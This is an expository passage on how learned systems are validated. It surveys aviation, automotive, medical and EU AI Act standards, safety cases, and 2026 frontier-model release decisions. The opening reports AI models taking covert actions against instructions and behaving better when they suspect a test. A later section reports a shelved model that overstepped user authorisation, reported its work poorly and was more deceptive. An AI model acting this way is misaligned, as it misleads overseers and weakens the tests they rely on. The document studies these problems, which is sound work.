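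*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that training reduced the rate at which OpenAI's o3 acted covertly against its instructions from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and experiments that changed this awareness changed the rate of covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore apply only when a model suspects it is being tested. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, o3's beliefs about its grader also changed how often it broke a promise.

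If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the test conditions don't match those of use, and running more trials cannot fix this. Suppose a model completes 30,000 honesty trials without a failure, but behaves well in 90% of them because it recognises them as tests. Only the other 3,000 are evidence about its behaviour in use, so the limit on its failure rate there is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the trials set no limit. Developers rarely know what share of the trials a model recognises, because it can suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

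## Attempts to agree on validation standards

A published standard can settle choices for a whole industry that statistics cannot, such as a test's conditions, metric and threshold. DO-178C, for example, specifies how thoroughly tests must exercise the code in the most critical aircraft software. Several standards bodies have tried to write something similar for learned systems. They have mostly agreed on the steps developers should follow and the records they should keep, but have mostly left developers to set the numerical requirements.

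### Aviation's joint committee

Aviation has the longest public record of attempts to agree on validation standards. In 2019 SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, the European body for standards on aviation equipment, set up a joint committee of people from industry, regulators and universities, known as G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. According to EUROCAE's *New working group* (2019), the committee was to begin with a report on where existing standards fall short, due within six months. The report took 22 months and came out in April 2021. A 25-page list of agreed terms followed in December 2024. According to SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), the list contains no guidance or objectives.

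The committee's main product is the standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. SAE's first ballot on a draft closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides the committee presented to American regulators. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited the public to comment from 1 August to mid-September. The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication for June.

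It missed that date. In April 2026, EUROCAE (2026) reported that the committee had resolved all the formal objections and expected to publish between July and September. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's own page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026 and the next meeting on 7 December. The committee had also planned to publish a report on use cases, with worked examples for engineers, by mid-2026. That report is now due in June 2027, along with other supporting material.

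### What the existing rules could not handle

SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) explains that, for the report, the committee reviewed the standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware to see whether they were compatible with machine learning. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, summarise the answer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They wrote in 2025, while the draft was still changing.

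One concern was that existing standards call for tracing a system's parameters to written requirements, which engineers cannot do for a learned system. Those standards also provide no way to judge whether training data are complete, correct and representative, although gaps in the data can cause unintended behaviour that conventional tests are unlikely to find. The system's designers or users may also be unable to explain its outputs.

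Another concern was how learned components would work with conventional ones. Suppose a program that looks for runways in camera pictures misses the runway in 2% of frames. Software that receives its output has to tolerate the misses, perhaps by ignoring a gap of one or two frames. If misses were independent, the probability of missing the runway in three given consecutive frames would be 0.02³, or 8 in a million. But fog that hides the runway in one frame will probably hide it in the next, so the designer of the receiving software needs to know how the misses cluster as well as their average rate.

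The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* likewise notes that the certification specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning. A special condition is a set of extra requirements that a regulator sets for one project when its general rules do not fit.

### The draft, step by step

The draft covers only some systems. Developers must first assess how badly a failure could affect the aircraft, as they would for any system. If the result is above level C, the middle of the five levels of criticality, the draft does not apply. It also excludes models that keep learning in service and models trained without labelled examples.

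The unit that developers have to assure is the "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models together with the data processing needed to run them. Including the processing makes sense, because a fault there can be hidden by training and then reappear when somebody repairs it. Engineers who know the V-shaped model of development will find a second V joined to it, which makes a W. The first V covers the model and the second covers its installation on real hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the steps, which the runway program can illustrate:

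1. **Safety.** Engineers decide what could happen if the program misses a runway or reports one that is not there, and set its level of criticality. This part of the work is largely the same as for conventional systems.
2. **Requirements and architecture.** They write down what the constituent must do, for example find the runway from five kilometres away in at least 98% of daylight approaches, and how its parts fit together.
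3. **Data management.** They set quality criteria for the data, collect and prepare pictures, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
4. **Model design.** They build, train and tune the network.
5. **Validation.** They check that the requirements are correct, complete and suitable. A team might find here that nobody had considered runways covered in snow.
6. **Verification.** They check that the data sets, the descriptions of the data processing and the trained model all meet their requirements.
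7. **Implementation.** They move the model to the aircraft's computer and show that it still performs as it did after training. The existing standards for software and hardware then apply to the code and the chips.

The last step addresses the implementation gap that also affects proofs about networks. Engineers cannot detect this gap by checking the code or the chip alone, so they have to run the integrated system and compare it with the trained model.

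The draft specifies these steps, the objectives for each and the evidence that developers must keep, and it requires less at lower levels of criticality. It does not set figures such as the five kilometres or the 98%. The committee's slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", but those thresholds come from the requirements for the particular system. A company that chose 90% and could defend that choice in its safety assessment would be following the same process as one that chose 99.9%.

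### What the European and American regulators want

The standard is useful only if regulators accept it. DO-178C works as a common route to approval because both the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognise it. Both agencies took part in the new committee but, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, had reservations about the draft.

EASA has worked from general rules towards individual products. Its central idea is "learning assurance", which means planned work to establish, with enough confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs, generalises and withstands disturbances as required. Its concept papers divide this work into numbered objectives. Developers must choose suitable performance metrics, define and check data quality, and test the model on independent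 data that reflect operating conditions. They must also record how they produced each version of the model, and repeat parts of the work if the hardware changes.

One objective calls for quantified limits on how much worse a model could do on new data. EASA expects developers to combine testing with theory, but simple theory gives very loose limits for large networks. If a network has k parameters of 32 bits each, training can produce at most 2^(32k) different networks. A standard result gives a limit on the gap between training error and true error that holds for all of them at once, with 95% confidence, after training on n independent examples:

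gap ≤ √((32k ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n).

With a million parameters and a million examples, the limit is 3.3, or 330 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 100%. Reducing it to one point would take about 110 billion examples. A separate test set gives a much lower limit. The limit then has to hold for only one network, so the first term disappears, and 10,000 test examples give a limit of about 1.2 points. Researchers have found sharper theoretical limits, but a regulator would still have to decide which to accept, and all of them assume that the new data come from the same source as the old.

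The FAA has started with individual products. Collins Aerospace asked it to approve a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network replaced an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose a function of low criticality, level D, where the pilot can ignore the advice. The company described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed in writing on how this evidence would satisfy the existing rules. The agreement covers several categories of equipment, so it can serve as a precedent for more than one product.

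The FAA's objection to the draft standard is that it puts too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. It wants requirements, and evidence for each of them, on six properties:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones
- how the model behaves inside and outside its intended conditions
- the expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in the outputs
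- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

Results from elsewhere in machine learning and software engineering support both sides of this dispute. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers by an identical process, and some coped much better than others with pixelated pictures. This favours the FAA's position, because a record of the process would not have revealed which model a team had ended up with. But tests of a finished product cannot establish very low failure rates in any reasonable time, which is a large part of why aviation came to rely on evidence about process. A regulator would sensibly ask for both kinds of evidence, and the disagreement is mainly about which should carry more weight.

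EASA was mainly worried about timing, because it wanted to refer to the standard in new European rules. It also insisted that the standard keep covering air traffic management as well as aircraft, that it deal with the whole path from requirements to installed model, and that it reflect practice across a wide range of projects. The last condition takes time to meet, since few projects have been through certification.

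There is still no agreed guidance for levels A and B, and EASA declines to accept learned components at those levels for now, citing limited experience and a lack of accepted methods. This cut-off is easier to understand given how impractical failure-free testing becomes at the higher levels. Aviation rules tolerate a failure with major effects, the kind associated with level C, about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes 300,000 hours without such a failure, or one year for 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. For level B, the tolerated rate is about once in 10 million hours, so the same fleet would need 100 years. The comparison is rough because regulators do not assign failure rates to software itself.

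If EASA and the FAA adopt different processes, manufacturers will have to certify the same product twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that the cost could keep learned systems out of aircraft. Their employers would pay that cost, so they have an interest in the argument, but the duplication would be real. They suggest that the two regulators assess some projects together, recognise each other's findings under an existing safety agreement, and publish interim guidance on common uses.

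### EASA's proposed rules

On 10 November 2025, before the committee had finished, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents it as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). These levels describe how much a system does by itself and are separate from the A to E scale of criticality, so a Level 1 system could still be critical if pilots rely on its advice at a dangerous moment.

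Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to separate parts of aviation. The first proposal acknowledges ED-324, a standard that is still in draft.

On 3 June 2026, EASA also released a third version of its concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. This version adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (programs that reason with explicit rules) and Level 3 systems, for which a human user may be at a distance or absent (EASA, 2026). The joint committee has postponed reinforcement learning to a second issue of its standard, and its report on what would have to change is not due until June 2027.

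In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) lists questions for companies that want approval. The questions include how a company selected and labelled its data, whether the data are representative, what validation evidence it has for abnormal and rare conditions, and how it will detect any decline in performance in service. A company has to answer each question and defend the answer, but the paper sets no numerical threshold for passing.

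The paper gives a definite rule for software tools, which does not require measuring a tool's accuracy. If people or other programs fully and independently check everything a tool produces, the tool may not need its own approval. If someone relies on its output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool needs approval to a standard that matches the risk. An AI program that drafts maintenance schedules could therefore need approval at one airline but not at another where engineers recalculate every schedule.

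### Cars

Carmakers have to combine several documents. ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the possible harm, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver could control it, and these ratings determine the integrity level, from A to D. For random hardware faults at level D, the standard offers a target of less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, but it has no comparable figure for how often a pedestrian detector may miss a pedestrian.

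A detector can also miss a pedestrian when nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its design is inadequate for the situation, or when people misuse it in a foreseeable way. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must show that the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. They must define acceptance criteria and validation targets, such as a number of test kilometres, and explain why these are adequate.

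ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the two older standards to AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement than a full international standard, so ISO can publish it sooner. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data through a defined life cycle, and give an organised argument that the component meets its requirements. The amount and kind of data they need depend on that argument.

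UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020 and issued in a third edition in 2023, relies on a safety case, a structured argument that the whole vehicle is safe. The standard lists many topics the safety case must address and requires an independent assessment of it, but sets no pass or fail criteria for safety on the road. Two companies could therefore both conform to UL 4600 with different limits on crash rates. The aviation committee drew on this standard for its own draft.

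### Medical devices

The FDA reviews many devices before they go on sale, so it can judge a manufacturer's choices one product at a time. It has issued broad draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, and in December 2024 it finalised narrower guidance on how a manufacturer can retrain a model without asking for a new review each time.

In 2022, Congress provided a legal basis for predetermined change control plans. Each plan contains a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol.

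Suppose a company sells a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays and expects to retrain it every year on images from new scanners. Its plan might require a new version to reach a sensitivity of at least 90%, to be no more than one percentage point worse than the old version on any scanner, and to pass when tested on images from three hospitals that supplied no training data. The company proposes those figures, and the FDA decides whether they are good enough. If a retrained version fails, the company cannot use the plan to release it.

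Such a plan deals with one problem of retraining, because the manufacturer commits to a test before seeing the result. The company and the reviewer must still negotiate which test to use. A company that draws up a plan for a different disease cannot simply copy the figures, since missing a case of pneumonia has different consequences from missing a small benign cyst.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, lists uses that count as high-risk, from recruitment software to safety components of machines. Article 10 requires the data sets for such systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors", but does not define how representative is sufficient. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains that the law states the outcomes and legislators expect technical experts to fill in the details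 in standards, which the experts can update as methods improve. Companies may comply in other ways, but once the EU has formally listed a harmonised standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, share the work in a committee called JTC 21. In 2023 the European Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including data quality, accuracy, robustness and risk management. The committee missed the April 2025 deadline. In October 2025 a draft on quality management became the first of the requested standards to go out for public comment. That month the two bodies also agreed to shorten their usual procedure for the most delayed standards.

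The delay put pressure on the law's timetable. EASA (2024) reproduces a Commission presentation with the original deadlines, which were August 2026 for most high-risk uses, 24 months after the Act entered into force, and August 2027 for AI in already regulated products, 36 months after. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the obligations until the standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in already regulated products.

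Private certifiers have started to offer their own schemes. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) observe that practical schemes for certifying AI "remain scarce" and present one from TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company with a commercial interest in supplying them.

The efforts in all four fields divide the work between the standard and the developer in much the same way:

| Field | What the documents fix | What the developer must justify |
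|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (ED-324 draft) | Development steps, objectives by criticality, records, no use above level C | Performance thresholds, metrics, amount of data |
| Cars | Hazard ratings, scenario analysis, topics a safety argument must cover | Acceptance criteria, test distance, which scenarios to test |
| Medical devices (change plans) | Three parts of the plan, limits on what may change, FDA authorisation | Test data, performance limits for each new version |
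| EU high-risk systems | Risk management, data governance, documentation, human oversight | What is "sufficiently representative" and how much accuracy is appropriate |

All four also expect developers to define where and how the system will be used. Developers can't skip this step, but they choose the limits themselves. Narrower limits make the system easier to test but less useful.

### Why agreement is slow

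The hardest technical obstacle is that there is no accepted measure of how representative data is. Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on a sample would perform adequately on operational data it had not seen. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a two-year research project, which the agency later oversaw, by Airbus Protect, the French measurement institute LNE and the company Numalis to find concrete ways of showing this. The project studied how to assess generalisation, robustness, and the completeness and representativeness of data.

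Reasonable people can define a "complete" set of test pictures very differently. Suppose engineers describe the runway program's operating conditions by ten factors, such as light, rain and approach angle, and divide each into five ranges. Five well-chosen pictures can include every range of every factor once. Covering every pair of ranges from different factors takes a few dozen pictures, and covering every combination of all ten factors takes 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. Even the largest set would miss any factor that nobody listed, and it would give rare and common combinations equal weight. Few companies could afford to meet a standard that required the largest set, but a standard that required only the smallest would be of very little use.

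Methods also change faster than committees can standardise them. When the aviation committee began in 2019, supervised learning on fixed data sets was the obvious thing to standardise. The programme for EASA's September 2026 conference included research on large language models and reinforcement learning, neither of which is covered by the first issue of ED-324. A committee that widened its scope to keep up would take even longer to finish.

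Systems also differ in how much harm their errors can cause. Bad altitude advice wastes fuel, whereas bad advice from a collision-avoidance system can kill everyone on board. EASA therefore wants validation effort to match both the safety risk and how far people rely on the system. The AI Act covers an even wider range of systems, and one standard on accuracy may have to apply to both a hiring program and a machine's emergency stop. Often only broad wording can fit all the systems a standard covers.

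Standards bodies work by consensus, but their participants have competing interests. Aircraft makers want one approval that every regulator recognises. EASA wants a document in time for its own rules, and the FAA wants more evidence about the finished model. Trade unions and other groups take part in the European work on the AI Act, where the committee has a task group on inclusiveness. Outsiders can't easily tell how much any of these interests delayed a particular standard. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that confidentiality rules cover all ongoing projects. The 1,800 comments on the aviation draft show that people disagreed or wanted changes, but not whether they were defending a commercial position or correcting a definition.

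Some of the delay has nothing to do with AI. EUROCAE's standard for ground equipment in a satellite landing system took about a decade, according to the chair of the group that wrote it. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes another group that finished a specification for exchanging flight data in 2009 and published the revision only in July 2025, after a formal dissent and a second consultation. Seven years for a first standard on machine learning is therefore not unusual, but in this case companies were already building learned systems throughout that time.

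### The case for objectives without numbers

Many engineers would argue that a standard can succeed without setting thresholds. Committees often deliberately set objectives and leave the means open, particularly when a technology is new, because they do not yet know which means will work. In its annual report, EUROCAE praises a 2025 specification for a radar-like surveillance system for being "sufficiently agnostic so as not to constrain technological innovation", while detailed enough for systems to work together and meet operational needs. The aviation committee likewise describes its process for machine learning as based on objectives.

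Fixed numerical requirements can also become outdated. In 1986 EUROCAE set minimum performance requirements for the equipment aircraft use to measure their distance from a ground station. The document was still in use in 2026, although current equipment performs much better than the minimum. As a result, navigation systems that use these measurements cannot be given full credit for the better equipment, even though interference with satellite navigation has made it more important. A committee began revising the standard only in late 2025. If the machine learning committee had fixed an accuracy threshold in 2019, it might have had to revise it repeatedly since then.

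A threshold also means little unless the standard specifies the test conditions, such as the share of hazy pictures. A committee could specify them by publishing a standard test set, but developers would then tune their systems to it, and the set would suit only one kind of airport, camera and aircraft.

These are good reasons to avoid a universal accuracy figure, but the new standards still differ from the old ones. Although DO-178C also consists mainly of objectives and sets no failure rate for software, some of its objectives have a clear end point, such as exercising every decision in the code. Two auditors who look at the same coverage report will usually agree on whether a company has reached that point, but they may disagree on whether data is "sufficiently representative". In that case the committee has only passed the argument on to every applicant and assessor, and some assessors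 will be more lenient than others.

Experience may narrow these differences. If regulators publish what they accepted and why, the next company can start from a known case, as engineers in other fields do. The FAA's agreement with Collins is an early example, although it concerns a small network whose advice a pilot can ignore. People certifying more critical functions still lack such cases. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US government-sponsored report published in June 2026, notes that learned systems show great promise for flight control and collision avoidance, but finds continuing uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence.

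## How judgement about the application decides what evidence is enough

Standards leave most performance limits to developers, so someone has to decide for each application whether a system's test scores are good enough. The answer depends on how often the cases the system looks for occur and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The same scores, opposite verdicts

Suppose a classifier for a disease has a sensitivity of 90%, which means that it flags 90% of the people who have the disease. Its specificity is 95%, which means that it clears 95% of the people who do not. One clinic uses it to screen the general public, 1% of whom have the disease. Another uses it on patients whom doctors have referred with symptoms, 30% of whom have it. If each clinic tests 10,000 people, the expected results are:

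| | Screening (1% ill) | Referrals (30% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 90 | 2,700 |
| Ill people missed | 10 | 300 |
| Healthy people flagged | 495 | 350 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 15% | 89% |

Most alarms at the screening clinic are false. Healthy people outnumber ill ones there by 99 to 1, so the 5% of healthy people who trigger an alarm far outnumber the 90% of ill people who do.

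The screening clinic may still want the classifier. Suppose that correct decisions do no harm and that missing an ill person is c times as bad as a false alarm. The classifier finds 90 people whom the clinic would otherwise miss but raises 495 false alarms, so it is better than no test if 90c is more than 495, or c is above 5.5. The clinic could also treat everybody as ill. That would avoid the classifier's 10 misses but add 9,405 false alarms, so the classifier is better if c is below about 940. For the referral clinic, the same calculation favours the classifier if c is between 0.13 and 22.

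If c is 3, the referral clinic should use the classifier and the screening clinic should not. If c is 100, the screening clinic should use it, while the referral clinic would do better to treat every patient as ill.

The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same at both clinics. In practice, referred patients often have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect, so the classifier would need to be tested separately at each clinic. Developers also need a value for c to set the classifier's threshold, and they can't get it by testing the classifier. The value depends on what happens after an alarm, which could be a second blood test at one clinic and a biopsy at another.

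### Assessment guidelines from Aston and Lloyd's Register

In the 1990s, researchers at Aston University worked with Lloyd's Register, a company that assesses safety and quality, to turn such judgements into a procedure. They wanted people trained to assess conventional software to be able to assess neural networks too. *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* (Nabney, Paven and colleagues, 1997) describes the resulting guidelines and two trials of them.

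The guidelines cover both how developers built a network and how the finished network performs, on the grounds that neither is sufficient alone. Developers should define success at the start, keep the data under the same control as other project documents, compare the network with simpler models, and record random seeds so that others can repeat the work. They should also monitor the system in use for inputs unlike the training data. The guidelines mostly don't prescribe particular methods. For some points, the assessors had no quantitative test and could only check that the developers had followed accepted rules of thumb.

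The first trial concerned Questar, a product from Oxford University and Oxford Instruments that analyses recordings of brain activity to help clinicians diagnose sleep disorders. An expert needed about an hour to analyse a night's recording by hand, in steps of 30 seconds. Questar took 10 seconds and gave a wakefulness score for every second of the night.

The assessors praised the testing as "commendably thorough". The developers had compared Questar with manual analyses of 7,200 test samples and tried it under clinical conditions. Its results correlated with those of two experts. The developers had also drawn on 30 years of clinical experience to choose the network's inputs, searched systematically for a good network size, and kept scripts that let others repeat every experiment.

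The assessors also found several faults:

- The developers had set performance targets only at the end of the project, and had not explicitly defined who would use the product and for what.
- The error bars, which should show how uncertain each output is, were unreliable on new data.
- Questar tended to classify unfamiliar data as wakefulness, and nothing in the product watched for such data.
- Nobody knew how different types of recorder would affect the results.
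- Nobody had asked clinicians how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Setting a target after testing is a problem because developers who know the score can choose a target that it meets. The number of test samples may also overstate the evidence. If each sample covered one second, 7,200 of them would amount to two hours of sleep, and neighbouring seconds of sleep are usually alike.

How much the other faults matter depends on the use. Suppose an electrode comes loose for 20 minutes and Questar records the patient as awake. A clinician who looks at the recording can probably see what happened. If a company put the same program in a lorry to warn drowsy drivers, a loose electrode could keep the alarm from sounding when the driver fell asleep. The same 7,200 samples would therefore be much weaker grounds for approving the program for lorries than for clinical use.

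The second trial tested a prototype for engine management. Existing engines look up ignition timing and fuel injection in tables, with each input divided into about 16 bands, and interpolate between the measured points. The project aimed to replace the interpolation with a network. Engineers want good performance, low emissions, fuel economy and a car that is pleasant to drive, but the project's specification did not rank its objectives. Without a ranking, developers cannot know which loss to train on.

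They had used the sum of squared errors without checking its assumption that measurements are equally noisy everywhere. Suppose the typical measurement error is 1 unit at low engine speed and 3 units at high speed. The sum of squares gives a 3-unit discrepancy the same weight at both speeds. A loss that allowed for the noise would give it nine times as much weight at low speed as at high speed, because noise is less likely to explain it there.

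Nabney and colleagues concluded that assessors could validate a well-developed network about as effectively as conventional software, but two small systems, one of them unfinished, are limited evidence for this. The trials do support the narrower conclusion that a structured review can find important gaps that good test scores don't reveal. Both lead engineers found the assessment useful. But the guidelines have no formula for weighing thorough tests against missing error costs, so the assessors had to use their own judgement. Nabney and colleagues also expected the lack of standards to be temporary, but aviation's first standard for machine learning was still a draft in late 2026.

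### Safety cases

A safety case makes this kind of judgement explicit. Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define one as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The aerospace, nuclear power and car industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives the system must meet to be safe enough, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all this holds.

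In a hypothetical case, developers claim that their driverless shuttle on a university campus is acceptably unlikely to hit a pedestrian. The claim covers only one route, in daylight, at up to 20 kilometres an hour. They argue that the shuttle would hit a pedestrian only if three protections all failed: a learned detector that uses a camera, a laser sensor that stops the shuttle for any nearby object, and an attendant with a brake. Their evidence is that each protection misses one pedestrian in 100 in tests. If the misses are independent, all three will miss the same pedestrian one time in a million.

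An expert reviewer might point out that low sun can blind both the camera and the attendant. Suppose that low sun affects 1% of encounters with pedestrians, and that half of the camera's misses and half of the attendant's happen then. In low sun, each misses half of all pedestrians. The chance that all three protections fail is then about 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 25 in a million. The test result for each protection is unchanged, but the risk is 25 times as high as the developers argued. The reviewer found the problem by knowing about sunlight, and following the format of a safety case does not guarantee that somebody will think of it. People also have to decide whether 25 in a million is acceptable.

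For learned components, Hawkins, Habli and colleagues at the University of York set out a method called AMLAS in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021). It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role and the safety requirements that the whole system places on it.
2. Turn these into requirements for the model, such as how far away it must detect a pedestrian and in what light.
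3. Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements.
4. Show that the developers chose and trained the model sensibly.
5. Verify the model on data that the developers did not use.
6. Show that it still meets its requirements once it is part of the system.

Each stage comes with a template for its part of the argument, which makes it harder to leave a step out. In the shuttle example, the second stage would be a natural point to ask about low sun. But developers still have to fill in the templates, and AMLAS does not specify how many pictures taken in low sun the data needs to be complete.

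The safety engineer Nancy Leveson criticised safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports this conclusion and overlook evidence against it. The best-known example is the safety case prepared for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, before one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. A team whose model has done well on every benchmark could easily make the same assumption.

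As a partial remedy, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called in September 2026 for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report in the Chinese financial press, someone from another team must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, and the training team must respond. The document then goes to senior reviewers for research, safety and science, each of whom can veto the run.

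The dissent addresses Leveson's criticism directly, because one person's job is to find evidence against the conclusion. Several vetoes help less if the reviewers share the same assumptions. All of these people also work for the company that wants to train the model, though the guidelines give internal oversight bodies access to the documents too. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

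Under one of the guidelines, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, without anyone judging whether it should. People still choose the time limit and which alerts count as high priority, but they do so before an alert occurs, when they are under less pressure to let the run continue.

### Release and threshold decisions in 2026

On the day it published those guidelines, OpenAI also confirmed that it had cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than before but "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain said it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or report well enough on the work it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After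 It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model tended not to check back for further directions. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

Jain's statement gives no figures for overstepping or laziness. People at OpenAI had to decide how much overstepping was too much, and whether the model being less lazy made up for any of it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether another team with the same test results would have released the model. The decision does show that OpenAI's standard was strict enough to stop a flagship product shortly before the company's developer conference.

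Jain also said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company but sets an extremely high bar for those it ships to users. The same results can therefore be enough for internal use but not for release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, similarly describes containment during research; alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use; and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale for release.

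A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had made a decision under a written rule. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model meets this threshold if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover and exploit new vulnerabilities in many well-protected systems without someone directing it throughout. The rule required stronger safeguards during development and before release for a model that met the threshold. Whether Astra met it was partly a matter of judgement, because someone had to decide how many systems are "many" and which ones are well protected. OpenAI had first said only that Astra might reach the threshold, and changed its assessment after further tests.

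Anthropic also has written thresholds. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* describes the company's Responsible Scaling Policy as organised around safety roadmaps, regular risk reports, executive approval and external review. One threshold, for AI that speeds up AI development, applies if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. In November 2026, in an amended S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

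Under the rule, a forecast was enough, so Anthropic did not have to wait for proof. That is sensible if safeguards take time to prepare. But a company that expected less from its future models could have concluded that the same evidence did not meet the threshold.

The observed speed-up was in dispute. Five days before the filing, the evaluator METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers, so outsiders can't properly check either assessment.

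Even with full data, analysts could disagree about acceleration. Suppose a capability score used to rise by 8 points a year, but this year it rose by 5 points in the first half and 8 in the second. Progress was 1.6 times as fast as before over the whole year, but twice as fast over the second half. If a rule takes effect when progress reaches twice its old speed, it needs to specify the period, the tasks and the way of scoring them, or analysts could disagree about whether it applies.

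### Parnas's objection

David Parnas would regard much of this as a sign that engineers should not use such systems for important work. His criticism goes back to 1985, when he resigned from a panel advising on the American "Star Wars" missile defence programme. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he objected to programs built from heuristics, or rules of thumb. Their developers add a rule whenever they find a case the old rules do not handle, and end up with a program whose behaviour they poorly understand. He wrote that "one never knows when the program will fail."

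Parnas later extended the criticism to machine learning. *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Parnas, 2017) defines heuristics as rules based on experience but not supported by theory. He argues that people can use them safely because most people will ignore a rule when following it would be stupid, whereas a computer will follow it. He accepts a heuristic in a program if it only chooses among or orders solutions that the specification allows. He also accepts one that speeds up a search, provided the search will in any case either find a solution or establish that none exists. *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Parnas, 2018) combines these conditions into a single rule that heuristics should be used only when the correctness of the results does not depend on them.

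Some learned programs meet this condition. When a prover checks a property of a neural network, it may have to split a range of inputs into parts, and a learned program could choose which part to split first. A bad choice would waste time, but it could not make a false proof valid. EASA applies similar reasoning to software tools when people or other programs fully check their output.

A pedestrian detector does not meet the condition, because nothing else in the car can supply the right answer. Under Parnas's rule, it would be untrustworthy however well it scored. He considers programs that almost always work especially dangerous, because people come to depend on them and may not notice when they fail or be able to manage without them.

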